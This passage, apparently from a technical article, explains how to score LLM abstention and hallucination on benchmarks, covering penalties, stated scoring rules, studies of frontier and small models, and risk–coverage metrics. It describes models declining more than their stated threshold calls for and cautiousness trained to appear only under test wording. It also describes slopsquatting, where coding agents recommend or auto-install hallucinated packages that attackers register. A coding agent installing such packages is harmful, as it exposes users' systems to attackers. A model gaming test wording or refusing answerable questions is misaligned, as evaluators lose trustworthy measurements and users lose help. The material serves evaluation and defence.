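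When the penalty for a wrong answer is high, a few labelling mistakes can dominate the result. Whitehead and colleagues checked by hand the answers that had lost models 100 points each, and found that nearly all were wrong. Correcting the mislabelled ones changed the scores slightly but not the rankings. Scores on a small code benchmark are more sensitive to such mistakes. With a penalty of 9, Model C scores 5 points per 100 tasks. A faulty test that failed one of its 19 correct programs would reduce that score to zero.

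### Averaging over every cost

Instead of choosing one cost, an evaluator could average the score over all of them. Doing this with fixed counts doesn't work, because L grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so a single wrong answer would make the average infinitely negative. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, avoid this by asking the model to state its confidence, s, in each answer. Their Behavioral Alignment Score assumes that a user with threshold t accepts the answer if s is at least t and otherwise treats it as declined. Averaging over thresholds from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each, gives

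- a correct answer: s
- a wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns 0.9, and a wrong one with the same confidence costs 1.4. At 99% confidence, a wrong answer costs 3.6. If the true probability of being correct is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s), which is highest when s = p. A model can't gain by exaggerating or understating its confidence, so BAS doesn't have the F-score's loophole.

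BAS can still be misleading, because a few very confident errors can outweigh everything else. On AIME, a set of competition math problems, GPT-4o solved 11.7% and Mistral's small model solved 5.0%, but GPT-4o scored lower, at −5.06 compared with −1.68. A wrong answer with 100% confidence would make the score infinitely negative, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss from each wrong answer to 8.2. With a cap of 99%, the limit would be 3.6, and GPT-4o's score could not have fallen below about −3.2.

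BAS can also rise sharply without the model getting much better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues used 1,000 other questions to correct Llama 3.3's stated confidences, and its score rose from −2.97 to 0.02. The correction removed the model's overconfidence, but the model would have scored the same 0.02 by giving its overall accuracy, 19%, as its confidence in every answer.

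Averaging doesn't remove the choice of penalty either, because equal weight on every threshold puts half the weight on penalties below 1 and only a tenth on penalties above 9. Wu and colleagues also offer a version for safety-critical uses that puts more weight on high thresholds, which lowers GPT-4o's AIME score to −13.6. The models had to answer every question, so BAS measures whether their stated confidence would be a good guide to declining, not whether they actually decline.

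### How much harm does a wrong program do?

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that hallucinations in code do little harm, using the term narrowly for references to methods or libraries that don't exist. An invented method causes an error as soon as the code runs. The developer can then fix it or paste the error message back to the model, and coding agents that run their own code often do this without help. Willison sees the real danger in code that runs but does the wrong thing, especially since generated code tends to look tidy and convincing, and says developers should therefore always test it by hand. On this argument, L is small for an invented method and large for a silent bug.

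In *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, Krycho accepts that visible inventions are the least dangerous errors but thinks developers are right to lose confidence when they see one, because a tool that gets easily checked details wrong will probably make subtler mistakes too. This is a reason to expect more silent bugs, but it doesn't justify penalizing the invention itself heavily.

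Willison's claim that inventions show up as errors holds up fairly well for ordinary requests but poorly for impossible ones. In Dasu and colleagues' study, 43% of hallucinations could run, and the model presented about half of those with full confidence, so the user got neither an error message nor a warning. Nearly all of these came from impossible requests. Of the 70 hallucinations on the solvable controls, 73% would have failed when the code tried to install, import or call something, and only 11% could have run.

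It is weakest for invented packages, because an attacker may have registered the name, a practice called slopsquatting. Typosquatting, an older attack, relies on developers' typing errors, but in slopsquatting, as Churilov explains, the model has led developers to type the name. An attacker can find suitable names by asking popular models many programming questions and collecting the invented package names that recur.

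A package with the suggested name may also already exist for other reasons. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the package names their detector flagged as hallucinations were already on Python's package registry, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. Installing one of these wouldn't cause an error, though a lookalike isn't necessarily malicious. In Dasu and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M2.7 recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but that package is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

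Running the code and fixing the errors can even create the danger. Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* describes a case where generated code failed and the coding agent advised installing a missing package, `starlette-reverse-proxy`. The installation failed because no such package existed, but if an attacker had registered the name, following the advice would have run the attacker's code. When an agent installs packages automatically, people lose their last chance to notice the problem, and *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that malicious code could then steal data from the agent's environment or spread to other systems.

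Invented names can also spread beyond the conversation where they began. Aikido, a security company, found instructions to run an invented npm package, `react-codeshift`, in 237 code repositories. The instructions were in "skills", text files that tell AI agents how to do a task. There had been real attempts to download the package before an Aikido researcher registered the name to keep attackers from using it. Aikido and Trend Micro both sell security products, and their cases show that this kind of attack is possible but not how often it harms anyone.

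### How tests, review and deployment change the penalty

The estimate of L for a particular use is the average harm of a wrong program divided by the benefit of a correct one, both measured against a refusal. For example, a correct program might save a developer an hour, while a wrong one might waste six minutes if tests catch it, an hour if a reviewer catches it, and 20 hours if it reaches users. With these invented figures, L depends heavily on which checks catch the errors.

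| Checks in place | Caught by tests | Caught in review | Reach users | L | t | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that catch everything | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.1 | 9% | Model A |
| Good tests, then review | 80% | 15% | 5% | 1.2 | 55% | Model B |
| Review only | 0% | 75% | 25% | 5.8 | 85% | Model C |
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20 | 95% | No model |

In the second row, the 5% of errors that reach users account for about four fifths of the penalty. Better tests lower L mainly by stopping these errors. How much harm each one does depends on where the program runs. An error in a throwaway prototype may do none, while the rounding error in the bill-splitting program could corrupt months of invoices.

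Reviewers also have to spend time reading the correct programs. If reading each program takes 20 minutes, a correct one saves only 40 minutes, and every penalty in the table that involves review becomes 1.5 times as large. With review only, L would rise from 5.8 to 8.6 and the threshold from 85% to 90%.

A single penalty also treats all wrong programs as equally harmful. If the evaluator has labelled ungrounded code separately, that code can have its own penalty. An invented package has a small chance of causing a very large loss, so its penalty can be set to the average harm. If one invented package in 1,000 led to an attack whose harm equalled the value of 10,000 correct programs, the penalty for each invented package would be 10. Suppose 4 of Model B's 40 wrong answers relied on invented packages and the other 36 were ordinary bugs with a penalty of 1. Its score would be (110 − 36 − 40)/200,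 or 17 points per 100 tasks instead of 35.

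## Telling the model how errors are scored, and checking that it responds

If an evaluator applies any of these penalties without mentioning them in the prompt, the score partly measures how cautious the model is by default.

### Why a hidden penalty gives misleading scores

Three hypothetical models are equally good at programming. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, each has a 90% chance of solving any of the 40 easy tasks, a 60% chance on the 30 medium ones and a 20% chance on the 30 hard ones. Each can also tell the three groups apart. The models differ only in their confidence threshold for answering.

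| Model's habit | Correct | Wrong | Score, L = 0 | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 60 | 40 | 60 | 20 | −60 |
| Answers if more than 50% sure | 54 | 16 | 54 | 38 | 6 |
| Answers if more than 75% sure | 36 | 4 | 36 | 32 | 24 |

Each model comes first at one of the three penalties, although all three have the same knowledge. If the evaluator stated the penalty, all three could adopt the best habit for it, and they would tie at 60, 38 or 24 points, depending on the penalty. Any remaining gap between real models would come from differences in their knowledge, in how well they estimate whether their own answers are correct, or in whether they follow the rule, rather than from different assumptions about the scoring.

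An open rubric tells the model how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. Kalai and colleagues propose adding open rubrics to existing benchmarks instead of creating separate hallucination tests. They compare models to students, who guess more or less often depending on how an exam is marked.

For a penalty of 3, Kalai and colleagues instruct the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below 75%, and tell it that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. For a penalty of 0, they instruct it never to abstain and to make its best guess. They describe a reward for abstaining, rather than the equivalent penalty for errors, because they think this is easier to understand. A small test with penalties gave similar results.

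### Four frontier models with a stated rule

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They asked each question first without the rule, then with it at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also tested the consistency check described earlier, in which the model declines if its two answers disagree. When the stated penalty was 0, declining was pointless, so the model picked the better of its two answers.

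The table shows the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
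| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the model isn't told the scoring rule, the check lowers accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who wanted high accuracy would reject it. When the model is told the rule, the check improves every score, by 1 or 2 points at a penalty of 0 and by 3 to 12 points at a penalty of 1. It also helps at penalties of 3 and 9, so the developer has a reason to adopt it whichever penalty the leaderboard uses.

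This reversal is partly due to the design, since the check worked differently at a penalty of 0. A system that always declined when its two answers disagreed would still lose accuracy at that penalty. The stated rule helps because it lets the system decline when the penalty for errors is high and guess when it is low.

The table also shows how much a hidden rule can distort model comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points less accurate than GPT-5 without a rule, but only 4 points less accurate when both were told to guess. The scores imply that Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the questions when it had no rule, while the other three models declined less than a tenth. Declining more often put it ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4 at a hidden penalty of 1, but it came last once the prompt stated the penalty. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and didn't intend to rank the models, so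 the change in order matters more than the order.

With one exception, the models declined more often each time the threshold rose, but still not often enough. As a result, without the check, all four scored worse at penalties of 3 and 9 than they would have by always declining. This means each model was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered when the threshold was 75%, and on less than 90% when it was 90%.

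### Declining more often without following the threshold

A model may decline more often because of how the prompt is worded rather than because it is weighing the stated penalty. Moon separated the two effects in 12 small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, covering three stages of training in each of four model lines (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). Moon asked them 500 short factual questions using Kalai and colleagues' rule, with or without an extra line that limited the reply to an answer or the words "I abstain". The table shows the average share of questions declined.

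| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the stricter threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points. An evaluator who tested only one threshold with the extra line could easily mistake the high abstention rate for evidence that the model was following the rule.

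The second row might be flat because abstention had little room to rise from 93%. But abstention also barely changed in other open models Moon tested, which declined less often. As the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) went from 38% to 41%, Qwen3-14B from 63% to 66%, and Mistral 7B stayed at 50%.

Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold fixed at 75%, the model abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. When the prompt gave no threshold and only permitted the model to say "I don't know", the model abstained 55% of the time.

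The decisions on individual questions were inconsistent too. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it shouldn't answer the same question when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the extra line, each model made this kind of reversal on between 1% and 40% of questions across five thresholds, with an average of 13.5%. Moon notes that some reversals could be random, or could occur because the stated threshold changes the model's confidence in its answer.

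A model might fail to follow a threshold because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, gave the probability that it was correct and asked whether to submit it. With a probability of 70%, for example, the model should submit at a threshold of 50% and decline at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following this rule exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 models averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46 and Phi-4 reached 0.31, yet both barely changed how often they declined real questions. A model that uses the threshold in this simple exercise therefore won't necessarily use it when answering real questions.

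These results are for small models, whereas the frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the threshold. Moon also tested four of the small models on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of the same benchmark. Like the frontier models, they scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by always declining, but none declined detectably more often at 90% than at 75%.

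### Does the size of the penalty matter?

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested much larger penalties with a framework called RiskEval. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, penalties from 0.1 to 100. The questions were 128 from Humanity's Last Exam, 128 school mathematics problems and all of GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But the abstention rate hardly changed with the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of the models got most questions wrong.

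RiskEval stated the penalty but not the threshold, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. The prompt may also have encouraged answering, because after the scoring rule it told the model to provide its best answer. A second version added an instruction to decline if the model was not confident enough, and the results were almost the same. But that version still asked for a best answer, so its two instructions conflicted.

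Each model also stated its confidence in its answers. Wang and colleagues calculated how the models would have scored if a script had declined every question on which that confidence was below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, this improved the score of all ten models. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to −0.004 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it.

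This conclusion is only partly convincing for Humanity's Last Exam, because all ten models still scored below zero, the score for always declining. Their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 47 to 85 percentage points on average. The conclusion is more convincing for GPQA Diamond, where the difference was at most 26 points for nine of the ten models. Moon also applied thresholds outside the model, to a corrected confidence score. Coverage fell from 46% to 17% and then 4% as the threshold rose. At some thresholds, a correction based on one set of questions made the results on another set worse than always declining.

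Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *I-CALM* a change to the scoring that did affect behaviour. They told GPT-5 mini that a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, then varied the reward for saying "I don't know". They tested it on more than 14,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. If a wrong answer loses L points and declining earns r, answering has a higher expected score than declining when the chance of being correct is above (L + r)/(1 + L), which gives the thresholds below.

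| Reward for declining | Threshold | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% |

Mentioning a small reward reduced coverage by 16 points, although the threshold rose by only 10. Quadrupling the reward raised the threshold by another 30 points and reduced coverage by only 4. This fits Moon's results, in which adding a rule increased abstention but changing its threshold did not.

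Zong and colleagues also tried extreme values. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini declined 47% of the questions it would have got wrong, compared with 48% before, which agrees with RiskEval. When they instead raised the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40, the share rose to 78%. A correct answer still earned only 1 point, so the model would have maximised its score by declining every question, but it answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

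The effect of simply permitting a model to decline varied greatly between models. An instruction to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know reduced GPT-5 mini's coverage from 97% to 29%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from almost 100% to 70%. Llama 3 8B went from answering 96% of questions to 0.2%.

Models can also decline when they shouldn't. Moon cites work by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a stated threshold of only 10%. To detect this error, an evaluator needs some settings in which guessing raises the expected score. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) included one where a correct answer to a four-option question earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. A random guess has a 25% chance of being right, which is above the 11% threshold, so a model should never refuse. According to Moon, the frontier models in that study refused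 more as the penalty grew but didn't maximise their scores, and they chose better when the decision to answer was a separate step.

### Three things to check

Moon recommends that evaluators who state a scoring rule report three results together, because a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The first is how often the model declines. This shows whether it ever uses the option to decline, but a high rate may come from the prompt's wording alone.

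The second check is whether the model's decisions follow the threshold. Coverage should never rise when the penalty rises, and a model that declines a task at a low penalty shouldn't answer it at a higher one. Passing isn't sufficient, since a model that always declined would also pass.

The third is which tasks the model answers. To find out, the evaluator has to know what would have happened on the declined tasks. Zong and colleagues asked the model for a best guess after each "I don't know", then calculated two rates:

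- Error capture = tasks declined that the model would have got wrong ÷ all tasks it would have got wrong
- Correct answer retention = tasks answered that the model would have got right ÷ all tasks it would have got right

Model B from the earlier examples solved 110 tasks, failed 40 and declined 50. When it had to guess on those 50, it solved 10 and failed 40. Its error capture is therefore 40/80, or 50%, and its retention is 110/120, or 92%, which add up to 142%. A model that declined a random quarter of the tasks would have an error capture of 25% and a retention of 75%. The two rates add up to 100% for any model that declines at random, and to more than that if it tends to decline tasks it would have failed.

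Selective accuracy can't replace these two rates. When GPT-5 mini was simply told it could say "I don't know", it was wrong on 22% of the PopQA questions it answered, compared with 36% under Zong and colleagues' full method, which combined payoffs, stated confidence and a list of principles about honesty. But it also withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, compared with 19% under the full method. The two rates added up to 134% with simple permission and 144% with the full method.

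A model should also do better than a simple alternative with the same coverage. When Zong and colleagues sorted GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence and kept the top ones, as many as their full method had answered, the rates added up to 148%. The full method did slightly worse than sorting for this model, but better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and much better for Llama 3 8B.

Asking for the guess in the same prompt may make the model more likely to decline first, because it will get to answer anyway. A separate forced-answer run avoids this, but the model may then write a different program from the one it would have submitted.

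### Evidence from programming tasks

All of these experiments used factual, science or mathematics questions. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tried a similar instruction on code in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*. Their prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than 95% confident, warned of a high penalty for mistakes and allowed "I don't know" with no penalty. They report that the prompt didn't reliably make models decline tasks they would get wrong.

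The published evidence is one example from MBPP, a set of introductory Python problems. The task is to check whether a number is the difference of two squares, but OpenCoder, a model with 8 billion parameters, wrote a program that checks whether it is the *sum* of two squares. The two checks differ for 3, which equals 4 − 1 but isn't the sum of two squares. Rathnasuriya and Yang say they saw the same pattern in the other models they studied, CodeLlama 7B, DeepSeek-Coder 7B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, but they give no count of refusals for any of the four models.

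Without counts, we can't tell whether the models never declined or declined often but missed some of their errors. We also can't tell whether they would have declined less at a threshold of 50%, because the prompt had only one threshold. The study doesn't cover large proprietary models or agents that can run their code before deciding. The study is a reason to test whether code models respond to a stated rule, but it is weak evidence that they don't.

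### The objection that users rarely state a penalty

Programmers who ask for a function don't normally say how heavily a wrong answer will be penalized. Kalai and colleagues concede that hidden scoring rules have the advantage of resembling real use, since users rarely specify a confidence threshold. They add that a hidden rule with a suitable penalty for each situation could test whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, although such penalties are hard to set.

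The objection is a good reason to keep a run without any rule, because a model might follow stated penalties perfectly and still guess at everything when nobody mentions them. It is a weaker reason to avoid stating penalties at all, because a company that builds a coding tool can put a rule in the instructions sent with every request, even if its users never write one. The company then needs to know whether the model will follow the rule.

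A more serious risk is that developers could train models to be careful only when a prompt uses the test's wording. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to decline according to thresholds of 50% and 90%. At a threshold of 75%, the trained model answered only 1% of the questions. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, it answered more than 93%, even though the rule was still in the prompt. It also answered fewer questions at an untrained threshold of 30% than at 50%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. A second version, trained on four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it also stopped being cautious when asked for a short reply. Evaluators should therefore use some thresholds and wordings that developers haven't seen.

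### A prompt protocol for a code benchmark

The evaluator runs the same model on the same solvable tasks several times, in separate conversations with the same settings, changing only the text after the task description.

| Run | Text added to the task | What the run measures |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | None | How often the model declines by default |
| Forced answer | Submit your best program, because declining counts as a failure | Which tasks the model can solve |
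| Declining allowed, no scores | How to decline | The effect of the wording alone |
| Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 | How to decline, the scores and the threshold | Whether the model responds to the cost of an error |

The third run is a control, and Moon's results show why it is needed. Without it, an evaluator might attribute an effect to the penalty when merely mentioning the option to decline caused it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used this kind of control with 11 frontier models in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Their baseline prompt for mathematics problems already allowed "I don't know", and the version with a penalty of 100 added only the scores and an instruction to maximise them.

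For a penalty of 3, the added text could be:

```text
A program that passes every hidden test scores 1 point.
A program that fails any hidden test loses 3 points.
Declining scores 0 points.
Submit a program only if you are more than 75% sure it will pass.
To decline, reply only with: I can't solve this.
```

Only the 3 and the 75% change between penalties. Stating both numbers keeps a model from failing just because it miscalculated the threshold. The text should also define a correct program, since a model might otherwise answer as if a partly working one earned some credit. Because paraphrases can change the abstention rate so much, the evaluator should repeat at least one penalty with a different wording. Repeating one with the same wording shows how many decisions change by chance, as a baseline for counting reversals.

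Here are possible results for two invented models on 200 tasks. In the forced-answer run, each solves 120 and fails 80.

| Penalty | Model D: correct, wrong, declined | Model D: points per 100 tasks | Model E: correct, wrong, declined | Model E: points per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112, 30, 58 | 41 | 90, 12, 98 | 39 |
| 3 | 90, 12, 98 | 27 | 90, 12, 98 | 27 |
| 9 | 60, 3, 137 | 16.5 | 90, 12, 98 | −9 |

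The two models look identical at a penalty of 3, but results at the other penalties show that only Model D adjusts to the penalty. A company could therefore use Model D for both prototypes and invoicing software by changing one line of the prompt. Assuming each model would solve the same tasks in every run, Model D's error capture rises from 63% to 96% as the penalty increases from 1 to 9, while its correct answer retention falls from 93% to 50%.

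## Measuring the whole trade-off with a risk–coverage curve

Each run of Model D gives one combination of coverage and selective error rate: 71% and 21% at a penalty of 1, 51% and 12% at 3, and 31.5% and 5% at 9. To measure the combinations between these, an evaluator would have to rerun the whole benchmark with other penalties. A model that ignores the penalty, such as Model E, would give the same combination on every run.

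With a confidence signal, the evaluator can get all the points from a single run. The signal is a number for each answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct, such as the model's stated confidence or the agreement between several sampled answers. The evaluator makes the model answer every task, tests the answers and sorts them by the signal, highest first. The error rate in the top half of the list is the selective error rate at 50% coverage, the error rate in the top three quarters is the rate at 75%, and so on. The plot of selective error rate against coverage is the risk–coverage curve.

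Some evaluators have no usable confidence signal. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 15,000 questions using only their decisions to answer or refuse. The models were offered through online services that make internal confidence values hard to get, and asking a model to state its confidence can change how it behaves. Each model then contributes only one point. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) plots such points for leading models on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the models answered nearly every question, and the more reliable ones declined a lot. A line through these points wouldn't be a risk–coverage curve, because each point comes from a different model with different knowledge.

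### A curve for ten tasks

Suppose a model answers ten tasks and gets six right. The table lists the answers from the most to the least confident.

| Answers released | Newest answer | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Correct | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | Correct | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | Correct | 50% | 1 | 20% |
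| 6 | Correct | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | Wrong | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | Correct | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | Wrong | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | Wrong | 100% | 4 | 40% |

The curve jumps at each wrong answer and falls after each correct one, and it becomes smoother with more tasks. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots this curve for an image classifier on 10,000 pictures. The classifier's selective error rate was about 29% when it labelled every picture and about 6% when it labelled only the half it was most confident about.

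Geifman and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it (AURC), which is the average of the selective error rates at every coverage level. Here it is 1.886/10, or 0.189. Lower is better, but the area can't reach zero, because at full coverage the model must release its four wrong answers. The best possible order puts all six correct answers first, so the selective error rate stays at zero up to 60% coverage and then rises through 1/7, 2/8 and 3/9 to 4/10, which gives an area of 0.113. The difference between the two areas, 0.076, is the excess AURC.

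On a large benchmark, the lowest possible area under the risk–coverage curve is close to e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate at full coverage. For an error rate of 40%, that is 0.094.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the order of the answers by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The wrong answer in fourth place has three correct answers above it, the one in seventh place has five, and the last two have six each. The correct answer therefore ranks higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A perfect order scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

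Evaluators need to state how they calculated the area, because conventions differ. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) averages the selective error rates as above, while *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the plot, which would give 0.187 here. Ties in confidence can change the result more than this choice does. If the third and fourth answers had the same confidence, the area would be 0.189 with the correct one first and 0.222 with the wrong one first. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the area over random orders of tied answers, which would give 0.205.

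### What AUROC leaves out

A weak model can have the same AUROC as a strong one. Suppose a second model gets only four of ten tasks right, in the order correct, correct, wrong, wrong, correct, correct and then four wrong. It also has 20 of its 24 pairs in the right order, but at 50% coverage two of its five answers are wrong, compared with one of five for the first model. AUROC is useful for judging a signal, but a user also needs to know how often the model is right.

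AUROC also gives little idea of how many correct answers a user would lose. Yona and colleagues simulated a model with a 25% error rate and a signal with an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions, the user would get about 36 correct answers instead of 75. With an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28%, and it would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. In the studies of factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed, AUROC was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses depend on the simulated confidence values, because signals with the same AUROC can have errors in different parts of the ranking.

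### What the area mixes together

The area under the curve takes accuracy into account, but it doesn't show whether a good value comes from accuracy or from ranking. If a signal is random, the selective error rate is on average the same at every coverage, so the average area equals the model's error rate. A model with a 10% error rate and a random signal would have an average area of 0.10, which is better than the best possible area for a model with a 40% error rate on the same ten tasks.

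Even after subtracting the best possible area, the result still depends on the model's error rate. On a large benchmark, an equally useless random signal has an excess area of about 0.31 if the model's error rate is 40%, but only 0.09 if it is 10%. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) therefore divides the excess by that of a random signal, so that 0 means a perfect order and 1 a random one. For the ten tasks, the result is 0.076/(0.4 − 0.113), or 0.26.

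The area also gives great weight to the few most confident answers, because a wrong answer near the top of the list is in the calculation at nearly every coverage. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrite the area as a sum over the wrong answers, each with a weight that depends only on its rank. With n tasks, a wrong answer at rank k adds

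(1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n) ÷ n

With ten tasks, a wrong answer in first place adds 0.293 and one in last place adds 0.01. In the example, the wrong answer in fourth place adds 0.110 of the 0.189 total, more than the other three wrong answers combined.

### Generalised risk

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose a different curve to reduce this weight. It replaces the selective error rate with the generalised risk, which is the number of released wrong answers divided by the number of all tasks. This is the overall error rate, W/N, with everything below the cut-off counted as declined. For the ten tasks, the generalised risk is 0 at the first three coverages, 0.1 at the next three, 0.2 at the next two, and then 0.3 and 0.4. The average, called the AUGRC, is 0.14.

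A wrong answer in first place now adds 0.10 and one in last place adds 0.01, with equal steps in between. The difference from the ordinary area grows with benchmark size. With 1,000 tasks, a wrong answer in first place counts about 7.5 times as much as an average one in the ordinary area, but only about twice as much in the AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues also give a formula that separates accuracy, a, from ranking:

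AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2

The second term (0.08 for the ten tasks) is the part that remains even with a perfect order, and the first (0.04) is what ranking errors add. Their sum is 0.12, while the plain average of the ten points is 0.14, because the formula describes a smooth curve that starts at zero coverage. With 200 tasks and the same accuracy, the gap would be 0.001.

The choice of area can reverse a comparison. Here are two invented systems, each tested on ten tasks.

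| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, most confident first | 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Selective error rate at 30% coverage | 33% | 0% |
| Selective error rate at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 50% |

System P is more accurate and ranks its answers better, but its AURC is worse because its most confident answer is wrong, and that one answer contributes 90% of the area. Traub and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between two real methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. The method with higher accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC because it made a few of its 446 errors with high confidence, on photographs that were ambiguous or mislabelled. On a code benchmark, a faulty test that fails a correct program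 could worsen a model's AURC in the same way if the model was confident in that program.

On five of six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence methods. The choice of metric therefore matters, but this result does not show that AUGRC is better for every user. Generalised risk is always small at low coverage because few answers are released. If half of the most confident 10% of answers are wrong, the generalised risk at 10% coverage is only 5%. A user who wants only the most confident answers would do better with System Q, which AURC favours.

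Both areas treat all wrong answers alike. Lei and colleagues instead give each question its own error cost, based on language models' judgements of which mistakes would do the most harm. They prove that two systems with the same accuracy and the same confidence order can score differently on the resulting measure if their errors have different costs.

### Why an average may not fit the user

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets AURC as an estimate of the selective error rate a user would get if the target coverage were picked uniformly at random. Real users don't pick coverage at random. Someone who can accept at most 5% wrong answers would use the ten-task system at 30% coverage or less, where the error rate is zero. The whole area of 0.189 comes from higher coverages, which this person would never use. Someone with tests that catch every error would release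 all ten answers and needs only the last point on the curve.

If an evaluator knows that some coverages are irrelevant, Traub and colleagues suggest calculating the area under the curve only for the relevant coverages. The low-coverage end is also the hardest to measure. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, 5% coverage is ten answers, so one wrong answer changes the selective error rate by ten percentage points.

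### Calibration and ranking

A signal is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are correct, so that 70% of the answers with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. A signal can be calibrated without being good at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible.

| Signal for six correct and four wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC | Result of releasing answers above 75% |
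|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for all ten | Yes | 0.5 | No answers |
| 0.99 for the correct ones, 0.98 for the wrong ones | No | 1 | All ten answers, 40% wrong |

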